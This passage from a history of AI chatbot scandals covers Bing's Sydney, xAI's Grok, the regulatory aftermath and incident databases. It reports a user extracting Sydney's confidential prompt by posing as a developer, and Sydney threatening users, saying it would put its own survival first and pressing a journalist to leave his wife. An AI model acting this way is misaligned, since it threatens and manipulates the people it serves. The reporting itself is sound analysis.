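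Microsoft responded to the discovery by confirming the early tests. Futurism's *Beta Busted* quotes a spokesperson as saying that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature based on earlier models, and that the company had begun testing the feature in India in late 2020. Microsoft said that what it learned from those tests had informed the new Bing.

The support forum complaint is the closest parallel in this history to the O-ring erosion of 1981. The product had behaved in a way its makers did not intend, nothing bad had followed, and the launch went ahead on schedule. But one forum complaint is a weak signal, and nobody outside Microsoft knows whether it reached the engineers who could have acted on it.

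### Launch and threats

Microsoft presented the new Bing on February 7, 2023. Speakers at the event said the company had added safeguards at every layer, from the language model to the screen. They also described a new system that used OpenAI's model itself to look for risks. Microsoft then gave access to a limited number of users, a more cautious start than Tay's.

Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, was among the first. He posed as an OpenAI developer and persuaded the chatbot to reveal the confidential instructions that told it to behave as Sydney, then posted them on Twitter. When he asked the chatbot some days later what it thought of him, it searched the web, found his posts and called him a threat to its security and privacy. In another exchange it said it would probably choose its own survival over his. Other users got into absurd quarrels with it. One asked for showtimes for the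 new *Avatar* film, and the chatbot insisted that the year was still 2022 and demanded an apology when the user disagreed. Zvi Mowshowitz collected dozens of such exchanges in *AI #1*, his round-up of that week, and noted that people who had never worried about AI were now alarmed.

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, talked to the chatbot for about two hours on the evening of February 14. He asked about its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of the personality that people hide. The chatbot wrote about wanting to be free of its rules and imagined hacking computers and spreading misinformation. Then it declared its love for Roose and repeatedly told him to leave his wife. Roose published the transcript two days later, and it became the best-known record of the episode.

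Fortune (2023) described how Microsoft and OpenAI hurried to reassure the public. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that the conversation was part of the learning process and that nobody could have discovered such behavior in a laboratory. Yusuf Mehdi, who led Microsoft's consumer marketing, made the same case to Axios that month: "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes him as an example of a company insisting on testing its products on the public. Lee had written the same defense in 2016, but it was weaker this time because a tester in India had already found the hostility that Scott thought nobody could have discovered in a laboratory.

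### Why the model behaved this way

Microsoft attributed the behavior to the length of the conversations. The Bing team wrote on February 15 that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that it tended to reply in the tone of the person it was talking to. This explanation fits Roose's two-hour conversation quite well, but not the case of von Hagen, who got his threatening assessment almost as soon as he gave his name.

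Gwern offered a different account in the comments under *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, a LessWrong post that became the main forum for the dispute. Gwern guessed that Sydney was an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet announced, and that Microsoft had prepared it in a hurry with some sample dialogues instead of full reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that process, which developers usually use to finish a chatbot, people rate the model's answers and the developer trains it toward the ones they prefer. Without it, a language model continues whatever text it is given in a plausible way, so it tends to follow a quarrel with more quarreling.

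He was right about GPT-4. Microsoft confirmed the model in March and still named it a year later on its page explaining how the chatbot worked. His claim about hurried training has support but no proof. According to The Siasat Daily's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*, The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing to add the model to Bing without training it further, and that Microsoft had gone ahead. OpenAI had an interest in blaming its partner, and later accounts disagree about whether Microsoft used human feedback at all.

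Web search made the problem worse. An ordinary chatbot keeps no memory of a user after a conversation ends, but Bing could look up what people had written about it and bring that into the next conversation. It found von Hagen's posts this way, and as the coverage grew, its searches could return more text about a hostile AI named Sydney.

Many people also thought the chatbot was playing a part. Its training data included a great deal of fiction about machines that resent their makers, its instructions gave it a secret name and secret rules, and Roose then invited it to describe its dark side. A love-struck or rebellious AI was a natural way to continue the story. Willison's *Notes from Bing Chat* includes a post in which the journalist Benj Edwards blamed the way the chatbot was presented for its effect on users, and called it deeply manipulative to suggest that Bing had feelings.

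These explanations are compatible. Thin training would leave the polite character liable to slip, and long conversations, search results and leading questions would trigger the slips. Limiting conversation length is therefore only a partial repair, because it deals with some of the triggers but not with the underlying weakness, which came from a decision to launch the model before finishing it.

### The limits and how Microsoft lifted them

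Microsoft limited the length of Bing Chat conversations on February 17, the day after Roose's article. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported a cap of five turns, each consisting of one question and its answer. Once a user reached the cap, the chatbot cleared the conversation and started again. Microsoft said that only about 1% of conversations ran to 50 messages or more, so most people lost little. It began to loosen the limit four days later.

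| Date in 2023 | Turns in one conversation | Turns in one day |
|---|---|---|
| February 17 | 5 | 50 |
| February 21 | 6 | 60 |
| Early March | 10 | 120 |
| Mid-March | 15 | 150 |
| Around the start of April | 20 | 200 |
| Early June | 30 | 300 |

The measure in the first row is, by itself, a stopgap. Fortune mentioned Tay in its coverage of the new limits, and the comparison is reasonable because in both cases Microsoft removed the opportunity for bad behavior before correcting its cause.

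The later rows suggest that something besides the cap changed too. By mid-March, users could hold conversations as long as the ones Microsoft had blamed in February, and by June, twice that long. If the cap had been the only thing restraining the chatbot, the threats should have come back in large numbers that spring, but they didn't. Techyes, relaying a June 2023 news report, said that Microsoft had needed months of work to make long conversations possible again without strange outbursts.

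Microsoft has not published a full account of that work, but users could see some of it. From mid-February the chatbot ended conversations when people asked about its feelings or about Sydney. In early March the company added a choice of three styles (creative, balanced and precise) and updated the model to reduce invented facts and unexplained refusals. If the change to the model lasted, it counts as structural, though such a change can leave the company's release process the same.

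### Whether Microsoft bypassed the joint safety board

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models for major risks before their public release. In a description of its safety policies for the British government, Microsoft dates the board's procedures to 2021 and says the two companies applied them to several models, including GPT-4.

The claim that Microsoft skipped this review became public in June 2024 in a New York Times report that the NZ Herald republished. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, said he had been told that Microsoft began testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed this version contained GPT-4. By his account, the board learned of the tests from a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely toward users, and then did nothing to stop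 a wider release. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, disputed this at the time. He said the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models, and that a predecessor of the board had approved the first release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023.

Two later accounts support Kokotajlo on the main point. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarizes an excerpt from a book by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, who drew on insiders. Hagey wrote that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint committee's approval and that Altman had not told OpenAI's own directors. In 2026 a former OpenAI employee, Rosie Campbell, gave similar testimony in Musk's lawsuit against the company, as TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reported. Campbell did not think the model itself had posed a huge risk, but she objected to the precedent because she thought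 a company needs safety procedures it reliably follows before the technology becomes more powerful.

The Indian test probably did bypass the board. Sworn testimony is stronger evidence than a spokesperson's denial, and Microsoft said that the board reviewed GPT-4 but did not say that the review came before the test. However, the three accounts may all come from the same conversations inside OpenAI, so they may not be independent. It is less certain that Gupta was talking to GPT-4, because the forum thread doesn't identify the model.

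Both accounts reflect badly on Microsoft. If Gupta's chatbot used GPT-4, the company had seen nearly the same product insult a customer more than two months before the launch. If Shaw was right and it used a model of Microsoft's own, then two quite different models had used the same name and shown the same hostility. That would suggest the problem came from how Microsoft built the character, and an engineer could have found it by reading the complaint.

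### The ethics and society team

The Office of Responsible AI wrote the rules, and a separate ethics and society team helped designers apply them. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* gives the fullest account of what happened to the ethics and society team. At its largest, in 2020, it had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers. In October 2022 Microsoft moved most of them elsewhere and left about seven. John Montgomery, the vice president in charge, told staff that Scott and Nadella were pressing hard to take OpenAI's newest models and "move them into customers hands at a very high speed". When an employee asked him to reconsider, he declined but assured the staff that the team was not going away.

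On March 6, 2023, eighteen days after Roose's article, Montgomery told the remaining members that Microsoft was eliminating the team. The team had been trying to identify the risks of putting OpenAI's technology into Microsoft's products. The year before, it had warned in a memo that Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions, could imitate living artists almost perfectly, and had suggested blocking artists' names. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool without this safeguard, but the company said it had modified the tool to address the memo's concerns.

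Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, read the decision as a sign of the company's priorities. The timing is weak evidence that Sydney caused the decision or that Microsoft was being defiant, because the decision was part of a round of 10,000 layoffs announced in January, and the large cut to the team came before the launch. The timing does show that the scandal was not enough to save seven jobs closely related to it.

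Microsoft said that over the previous six years it had increased the number of people accountable for responsible AI, in both product teams and the central office. It later reported nearly 350 people working on the subject in May 2023 and more than 400 a year later, over half of them full-time. These are the company's own counts and include people who work on it only part of the time, but they still make it hard to argue that Microsoft stopped caring. However, the disbanded team had a skill relevant to a chatbot that threatens its users, a case the company had no rules for. One former member told Platformer that the team also wrote rules where none existed.

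### What became of Sydney

A year after his conversation with Sydney, Roose wrote in The New York Times that companies had tamed their chatbots. Microsoft had suppressed Sydney, and the leading products had become safer but so much duller that he found them somewhat frustrating. His article is the best evidence that the episode corrected developers other than Microsoft, since none of them wanted to be responsible for the next Sydney.

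Part of the change had come earlier, however. ChatGPT was already mild and evasive when OpenAI released it in November 2022, more than two months before the new Bing, because OpenAI had trained it with human feedback. The industry therefore knew how to make a polite chatbot before Sydney. Companies may have learned from Sydney what could happen if they skipped that training, and the episode certainly pushed Microsoft back toward a practice that its partner OpenAI had been following.

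The Sydney character also persisted after the product ended. Later models have learned from web pages that contain Sydney's transcripts and thousands of articles about them. In August 2024 Roose described how chatbots from other companies had become hostile to him. When asked how it felt about him, Meta's Llama 3 model produced a long rant that ended by saying it hated him. Roose suspected that the models had learned from coverage of Sydney to treat him as a villain. People experimenting with language models that have had no assistant training have also posted conversations in which the model speaks as Sydney.

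These reports are mostly screenshots, and nobody has counted how often models speak as Sydney. Imitation also proves little by itself, since a model trained on *Hamlet* can speak as Hamlet, and a model that speaks as Sydney after a suggestive prompt is doing the same thing. The Llama case is more interesting because the user did not ask for Sydney. If it happened as reported, publicity about one company's failure can supply material for later failures at other companies. A developer cannot remove the story from the web, even if it trains the habit out of its finished chatbot.

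### Depth, recurrence and cost

By depth of fix, the first of the five measures, Tay led to more than its reputation suggests. The principles, the central office and the standard all appeared within six years, partly because of Tay. The first section also raised the question of who can stop a release. If the accounts of the Indian trial are right, the new structure failed its clearest test on that question. In response to Sydney, Microsoft changed the model and made its manner of speaking stricter, but it has announced nothing to suggest that it changed who decides when a chatbot is ready.

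The record on recurrence is worse. Sydney was more capable than Tay, and it was hostile toward individuals, whereas Tay had mostly repeated slurs. In February 2024 the same product, by then called Copilot, told a user who had mentioned post-traumatic stress disorder that it did not care whether they lived or died. It suggested to another, the data scientist Colin Fraser, that he might have nothing to live for. Microsoft investigated, strengthened its filters and said that people had deliberately written prompts to get around its safety systems, which was essentially the explanation it had given on Tay's first day. Fraser denied having used any trick. But by 2024 Copilot was handling far more conversations than Bing had in its first week, and these incidents were scattered, whereas almost any early Bing user could find the pattern. Sydney's kind of failure became rarer after the repair but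 did not stop.

Neither episode hurt Microsoft much. Tay was an experiment that earned no money, and the company lost a research project and a few days of good press. Microsoft had a great deal at stake with Sydney, because it had invested $11 billion in OpenAI and told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. In early March 2023, within a month of the threats, it announced that Bing had passed 100 million daily users, a third of them new since the relaunch. But Microsoft didn't get the lasting gain it had hoped for. StatCounter estimated that Bing ended the year with about 3.4% of searches worldwide, less than one point higher than before the chatbot. Sydney may have put some people off, but most people already used Google and had little reason to switch, and nobody has separated the two effects.

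## Grok's run of episodes, 2025 to 2026

Microsoft had almost seven years between Tay and Sydney to write rules and open new offices, while xAI's chatbot, Grok, caused four widely reported scandals between February 2025 and January 2026. After each of the first three, xAI explained the failure and described a repair, so the next scandal tested that repair.

People can use Grok privately through an app or a website, or they can tag its account on X, where it replies in public. Most of the episodes involved the public account. Musk promoted Grok as a blunt alternative to chatbots he considered too politically correct, which gave xAI a reason to keep adjusting Grok's political tone. The quickest way to do that is to edit the system prompt.

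### February 2025: one line in the prompt

xAI released Grok 3 in mid-February 2025. Within a week, users who got it to display its system prompt found an instruction to ignore sources that accuse Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed the change. An employee had added the line without asking anyone, he said, and Fortune (2025) quotes his explanation that this person had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". xAI removed the line once users had pointed it out.

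Babuschkin also admitted that code reviewers had missed the change, according to eWeek. That failure explains more than the employee's previous job does, because it let one person alter what Grok told the public about the company's owner. The only remedy xAI described was reversing the change.

Users found the problem before xAI did, and Babuschkin defended the company by saying that it lets anyone see its prompts. The Decoder's *X chatbot Grok 3 rebels against Musk and Trump* (2025) pointed out that the prompt included an instruction never to display it. He replied that the instruction only kept the text from slipping into answers by accident.

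### May 2025: "white genocide"

For several hours on May 14, 2025, Grok's account on X answered unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary, by bringing up the false claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa. That month it also cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust.

xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt. Somebody had instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and had got around the company's review process to do it. As Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports, xAI then made three promises. It would publish its system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks so that no employee could change a prompt without review, and set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed.

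The February remedy had not been enough. A single person had again rewritten Grok's instructions on a subject close to Musk's interests, and this time the change never reached the reviewers. heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* noted that xAI never explained how an unauthorized person had such extensive access, or why nobody noticed at first. The company did not name the person either.

Some observers suspected that nobody had gone rogue. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* compared the February and May changes and recalled long-standing questions about whether Musk or his lieutenants were adjusting Grok's answers for political reasons. The evidence is mixed. Both edits favored Musk's views, but Grok had also often contradicted him on immigration and transgender issues, which it would not have done if its answers were closely managed to suit him. Whether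 the scandal corrected xAI depends less on who made the edit than on whether the new controls would prevent another. They were better than anything xAI had offered in February, and would have counted as structural change if they had worked and lasted.

### July 2025: xAI's account, step by step

On July 4, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that users should notice a difference. On July 8, Grok's account on X praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", the name of a robot villain in a 1992 video game. According to PinkNews' *Musk’s AI firm forced to delete chatbot posts* (2025), it took a person in a screenshot to be someone named Cindy Steinberg, accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in the Texas floods, and drew attention to her surname with a phrase antisemites use. It also posted graphic sexual threats against a user. xAI deleted posts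 and temporarily shut the account down.

xAI published its explanation on July 12. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI updated a code path "upstream" of the bot, in the software that prepares the language model's input, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. The update unexpectedly brought back a set of instructions that xAI had retired but never deleted.

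xAI ran experiments to find which of the old instructions did the damage. It blamed lines that told Grok to be unafraid of offending politically correct people, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. With these in force, Grok put being engaging ahead of its other values and echoed whatever extremist material was already in a thread. Staff noticed the behavior on the morning of July 8. The update had been live for 16 hours when the company disabled the bot, which puts the shutdown at about 3 p.m. xAI then removed the old code, rebuilt the surrounding system and published the new prompt.

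Musk said more briefly that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. In both explanations, the language model itself was sound. xAI said in its apology, quoted in The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*, that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model that powers @grok".

### Objections to the July account

The timing doesn't quite fit xAI's explanation. On July 6, a day before the update, Grok answered a question about Hollywood with remarks about its Jewish executives. That same weekend, xAI added a line to the published prompt telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them well. xAI deleted the line on July 8. It attributes the episode to the retired instructions and not to this newer one, though both push Grok in the same direction.

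The record also casts doubt on the claim that Grok merely echoed its users. The historian Angus Johnston pointed out that in one of the most widely shared exchanges, Grok introduced the antisemitic theme with no bigoted post before it, and persisted while several users argued back.

The statement that the model was not at fault is true only in a narrow sense. The retired lines asked for bluntness and a human tone, and none of them mentioned Jews or Hitler. If a model responds to those requests by praising Hitler, the lines have exposed a weakness in it, much as long conversations and leading questions did in Sydney. xAI's experiments could show what triggered the posts but not why the model was so easy to trigger. Blaming the lines was also convenient for xAI, because a company that blames its model has to retrain it, and xAI was about to launch a new one.

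In *No, Grok, No*, Zvi listed the February instruction, the South Africa replies and MechaHitler, and concluded, "Three (escalating) times is enemy action." The pattern alone can't show intent, but xAI had now attributed three failures in five months to three separate accidents (a newcomer's mistake, an unauthorized edit and some forgotten code). Each explanation made the failure look like a one-off, just as NASA's engineers treated their weak signals as products of circumstances too unusual to recur.

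All three promises xAI made in May were relevant to the July episode. It had kept the first by making the system prompt public, so journalists could read the line about politically incorrect claims. But the retired instructions reached Grok by another route, so the published prompt did not reveal them. The second promise was to check edits to the prompt, which would not necessarily have covered a change in the surrounding code. xAI did not say whether anyone had reviewed the update that restored the instructions. The third promise, constant monitoring, worked slowly at best. Staff saw the problem in the morning, but the bot kept running until about 3 p.m., at least three hours later.

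Internal documents that The Washington Post described in February 2026 suggest that Grok's controls were thin. They put its safety team, which was in charge of preventing major harms, at two or three people for most of 2025. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) compares that figure with a marketing firm's estimate of 83.5 million monthly users at the end of the year. The monitoring team that xAI promised in May may have been separate, but even if the user estimate is only roughly right, such a small safety team is hard to reconcile with that promise.

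### The surname fault

xAI unveiled Grok 4 on July 9, the day after the posts. That weekend, users who asked Grok 4 Heavy, a version that cost $300 a month, to give its surname and nothing else got the answer "Hitler".

xAI traced the answer to web searches in an explanation that Willison (2025) copied to his blog on July 15. Grok has no surname, so when a user asked for one, it looked online. By then the internet was full of reports and jokes about the earlier scandal, in which Grok had called itself MechaHitler, and Grok took its answer from them.

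Other evidence supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. TechIssuesToday found that answers varied from user to user, and that some people got "Smith", "4" or "none". That fits the explanation, since search results and a model's wording both change from one attempt to the next. Screenshots also showed chatbots from other companies giving Grok's surname as Hitler. If the screenshots are genuine, the cause is more likely to be the coverage that all these systems could find than anything peculiar to Grok 4.

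This was a milder failure than the one on July 8, because Grok was repeating what the web said about its name, not endorsing anyone. The cause also differed from that of later chatbots' hostility toward Kevin Roose, which he suspected they had picked up in training. Web search needs no retraining, so a headline can turn up in a chatbot's answers within days. Publicity is a penalty that may teach the developer something, but for a chatbot that searches the web, it also becomes part of what the chatbot reads about itself.

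xAI could have asked Grok 4 a few questions about itself and checked its answers before releasing it, but the launch came about a day after the scandal, which left little time.

xAI responded by changing the prompt again. It told Grok to base its replies on its own analysis and not on the behavior of earlier versions, Musk's statements or the company's position, according to TechEDT's *Grok chatbot now barred from referencing Elon Musk or calling itself Hitler* (2025). The mention of Musk addressed another fault that users had found in the same days. When they asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it reasoned that as an AI it had none, then searched for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject. In February an employee had to write an instruction to protect Musk from criticism, but by July the model was searching for his views without one.

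### What July cost and what followed

Governments reacted first. According to Maginative, an AI news site, Turkey blocked some Grok content after the chatbot insulted President Erdoğan, and Poland reported Grok's offensive remarks about Polish politicians to the European Commission. Linda Yaccarino, the chief executive of X, announced her resignation on July 9, but she did not mention Grok and had reportedly been planning her departure for months, so the table omits her resignation.

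| Date in 2025 | Event | Effect on xAI |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | Turkey blocks some Grok content | Cost, limited to one country and to particular posts |
| July 9 | Poland announces its complaint to the European Commission | Possible cost, with no immediate penalty |
| July 9 | xAI launches Grok 4 | Reward, on schedule |
| July 12 | Tesla, which Musk also runs, begins adding Grok to its cars | Reward |
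| July 14 | The Pentagon announces a contract worth up to $200 million | Reward, with the same ceiling as the contracts of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic |
| Mid-July | Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly call xAI's practices irresponsible and reckless | Cost to its reputation among AI researchers |
| August | Wired reports that the US government's purchasing agency has dropped Grok from a planned deal | Cost |
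| September | The same agency offers Grok to federal departments for 42 cents each | The August cost largely reversed |

The rewards are weaker evidence of indifference than they look. xAI had set the launch date before July 8, a military contract takes longer than six days to arrange, and Tesla's decision was in effect Musk's own. The rewards show that the scandal did not stop plans already under way. The purchasing agency's case is more informative, because the agency seems to have reacted to the posts and then changed its mind within weeks.

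Criticism from rival laboratories may have influenced xAI more than any government did. Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic objected mainly that xAI had released Grok 4 without a document describing its safety tests, which other leading developers normally publish. xAI published one in August, along with a general risk management framework it had promised for May. This changed its practice soon after people whose opinion mattered to its engineers had complained. But xAI already owed the framework, and publishing a document about tests does not establish who may stop a launch.

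Grok continued to produce embarrassing outputs in November 2025. It posted in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been used for disinfection, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers, and Paris prosecutors added the post to their existing investigation of X. Grok also ranked Musk above famous athletes for fitness, which Musk blamed on manipulative prompts. Neither episode was on the scale of July's, but the French post repeated May's offense, and the explanation for the flattery was the same as the one given in July.

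### The turn of 2026: images of real people

Just before Christmas 2025, xAI added a button that let users edit any picture on X with Grok, and some used it to undress people in photographs. In early January, Grok was producing about 6,700 sexualized images an hour, dozens of which involved children, according to Euronews (2026). Vergnolle writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. "At least" is too strong, because a campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, extrapolated the figure from a sample, but nobody disputes that there were a great many.

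This scandal also followed a warning. When xAI launched its image and video generator in August 2025, it included a mode called "spicy", and a reporter from The Verge who tried it got topless video of the singer Taylor Swift without asking for nudity. Unlike in the first three scandals, the product was working roughly as designed, so xAI could not blame a stray edit or a piece of forgotten code. In Vergnolle's view, the company deliberately removed safeguards or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value.

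X put the responsibility on its users. Its safety account wrote that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Microsoft also blamed users at first when Tay failed, but it apologized two days later. X first limited image generation on the platform to paying subscribers, which British ministers called insulting. In mid-January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Reuters tested the restriction and found that Grok still made sexualized images, even when the user said that the person had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*.

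None of xAI's earlier remedies could have helped. Publishing the system prompt and guarding it against rogue employees protect against a chatbot that departs from its maker's intentions, but xAI chose to release the edit button. The relevant remedy would have been a test of the button before launch by people with the authority to delay it, and xAI had not promised that after any of the three scandals.

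The image scandal fits awkwardly with the definition this history started from. No death was traced to it, but it injured particular people who could describe what had happened to them and sue. That seems to be the main reason governments responded to it differently than to the posts praising Hitler. Sexual images of a child are illegal almost everywhere, and the child's parents and lawyer can take action, whereas posts that praise Hitler are legal in the United States and many other countries and target a whole people.

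### Blocks, investigations and fines

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within days, and the Philippines followed. All three restored access within about a month, after the company promised safeguards. But on January 12, while the images were still in the news, US defense secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Grok would soon run on the Pentagon's networks.

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X the same day. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Nine months later, in its October update, Ofcom (2026) said that it had gathered its evidence and would now decide whether X had broken its duties on illegal content. If it thinks X has, it will issue a provisional view, and X can respond before Ofcom makes a final decision.

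The investigation has still changed some things. Ofcom could not investigate images made in the standalone Grok app, because the Online Safety Act covers chatbots only in part, but it persuaded SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) to restrict the app. According to Ofcom, the company blocked images of real people in revealing clothes, stopped people in Britain from using the app to make or view pornography, and barred its companion chatbots from sexually explicit conversations with them. These measures resemble patches, since they are filters and some apply only in Britain. But Ofcom is still checking on them ten months after the scandal, which no outside body did for the promises of May or July 2025.

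The European Commission opened its own case in January 2026 under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. The case was still open on December 3. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, although it was built into the platform. In one report, X acknowledged that people who share child abuse material work hard to evade controls, yet it rated the spread of such material a "low risk item". She argues that X was obliged to include Grok because it is either part of X or a system related to it. If she is right, the law already required X to assess Grok's risks before the scandal.

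The €120 million fine on X that news reports often mention near the Grok story is unrelated to the images. The Commission imposed it for breaches of transparency rules on December 5, 2025, before the edit button existed, and accepted X's proposed remedies in July 2026, as Satellifacts' *DSA* (2026) reports. It was still the only DSA fine on X in December 2026, according to a survey of the Commission's cases that month in inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. The Commission has found preliminary breaches in 20 cases against various companies and fined three. It defends this record by saying that its decisions must survive in court and that it wants better services more than penalties.

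Other authorities have acted under other laws. Ireland's data protection regulator opened an inquiry in February 2026 into X's handling of personal data in the images. California's attorney general began an investigation in January and ordered xAI to stop producing the images. French police searched X's Paris offices in February, and in March Le Monde reported that prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise the value of X. In the United States, victims have sued, and Vergnolle cites complaints that accuse the company of training its model on child abuse material and of leaving out "industry-standard guardrails". No court has yet upheld these allegations.

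If the French suspicion is correct, a scandal can't act as a corrective shock, because the company profits from the attention. But the suspicion is unproven, and the restrictions that X introduced in January suggest that this kind of attention also had drawbacks.

### Whether Grok produced the European ban

Since December 2, 2026, EU law has banned AI systems that generate sexually explicit or intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. This is the clearest candidate for a structural change in Grok's history because it is a legal duty that applies to every company.

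The order of events supports a direct link between the scandal and the ban. The Commission's proposal of November 19, 2025 to revise the AI Act was meant to simplify the law and did not include the ban. The edit button arrived a month later. In January about 50 members of the European Parliament called on the Commission to ban these apps, as European Newsroom reported. By March the Parliament wanted the ban in the revision, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, and on May 7 it reached agreement with the member states. The news agency AFP states that the scandal led to the ban. According to its account, relayed in Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*, the governments and the Parliament used a revision already under way to outlaw the practice explicitly. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member, initiated the measure.

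The ban had other causes besides the Grok scandal. Apps that undress people in photographs, such as DeepNude, had existed for years, and campaigners already wanted them gone. The scandal made their complaint urgent while a suitable bill happened to be open. That timing was rare luck, since a separate law would have taken far longer than eleven months. The revision would probably have passed with no ban without the scandal, but if no bill had been open, the 50 members might have got only a letter in reply.

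The ban's wording also shows Grok's influence, because it covers general chatbots as well as purpose-built undressing apps. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, companies may not market a system without reasonable safety measures against such images. The maker of a general chatbot must therefore build the safeguards before marketing it, whereas xAI added them afterward. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

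The same revision postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used by employers and police, until December 2027 or later. European legislators thus tightened the law on the one kind of harm that had just made headlines while delaying rules for other uses. This kind of correction is real, but it does not extend to related risks.

The ban also took effect with little enforcement in place. That day, nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU were still reachable, according to a count by the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the AI Act, fifteen months after the deadline, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. The Commission began by asking Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep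 undressing apps off their services, and it is taking comments on draft guidelines until January 8, 2027. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new rule when it had not yet finished applying the old one to X.

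## How companies responded across many AI incidents

Microsoft and xAI are only two companies, and people remember their chatbots because the failures were extreme. A history of such cases leaves out companies that quietly fixed ordinary failures. Since 2018, volunteers and researchers have been collecting reports of AI failures of every kind, and their collections give a rough idea of how often companies respond in each way.

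The best-known collection of AI incidents is the AI Incident Database, which the engineer Sean McGregor started. American accident investigators publish detailed findings after a plane crash so that other airlines can avoid the same mistake, and McGregor hoped that engineers and product managers would use records of AI failures in the same way. AI has no equivalent investigators, so the database relies on news articles that contributors send in. Editors group the articles about one event into an "incident", which can be any alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system. The database therefore covers Tesla crashes and deepfake scams as well as chatbots that insulted people, and some entries involve deaths or large losses.

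### Five official responses

In 2023 the editors began tagging reports in which a company publicly responded to its own incident, hoping that companies would explain what had gone wrong. For *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) downloaded all 962 incidents and their 4,743 reports in March 2025. They found 163 reports tagged as responses. These covered only 48 incidents, 25 of which had just one such report.

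Only five of the 163 reports were what the editors had wanted, an official statement that a company made on its own initiative. Most were not really responses from the companies. Many described what victims, parents or legislators had done, and others quoted a spokesperson answering a journalist or a regulator, often to blame somebody else. When Sports Illustrated was accused of running articles under invented authors' names, its publisher replied that a supplier had promised that humans wrote them. The developer of a hospital algorithm that predicted sepsis far less accurately than advertised pointed out that customers could adjust it.

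Richards and colleagues give that figure as five out of 64 reports in their results but five out of 163 in their discussion. The denominator of 163 is almost certainly right, because they also say that 97% of the tagged reports fail the definition. With 64 reports, only 92% would fail.

Richards and colleagues describe three of the incidents behind these statements: Microsoft's Tay, a security robot that collided with a 16-month-old boy in a shopping center, and the images that Google's Gemini chatbot made in 2024. In each case the company could hardly deny what had happened and promised to learn and improve, but didn't tell the public what it was learning or what it would do differently. Richards and colleagues are especially critical of Peter Lee's post about Tay. Most people accept that a developer should test a product on gradually larger groups, and Lee used this idea to present a "massive"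 audience on Twitter as the logical next step.

The criticism is a little hard on Google, because it concerns a short statement on X, and two days later the company published a longer post that did explain the fault. Explaining a fault also doesn't guarantee that it will be corrected. After Richards and colleagues had collected their data, xAI published an unusually detailed account of Grok's July 2025 posts, but Grok was denying the Holocaust again by November. A company that publishes no statement may still have repaired its product.

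### What companies do when they act

Researchers who count informal responses find many more of them. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) studied 1,060 incidents from a similar collection, the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository. In 51% of them, the party at fault had at least made a public statement. But the researchers found some remedy for the people affected in only 15%, and compensation in 6%. Some reform followed 28% of the incidents. Law or policy changed after 7%, and the company discontinued the product or feature after 4%.

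A language model did most of this sorting, and it agreed with human coders on 87% of the actions in a test sample. A gap of one or two points between categories therefore means little, but the gap between 51% and 4% is too large to be explained by sorting errors.

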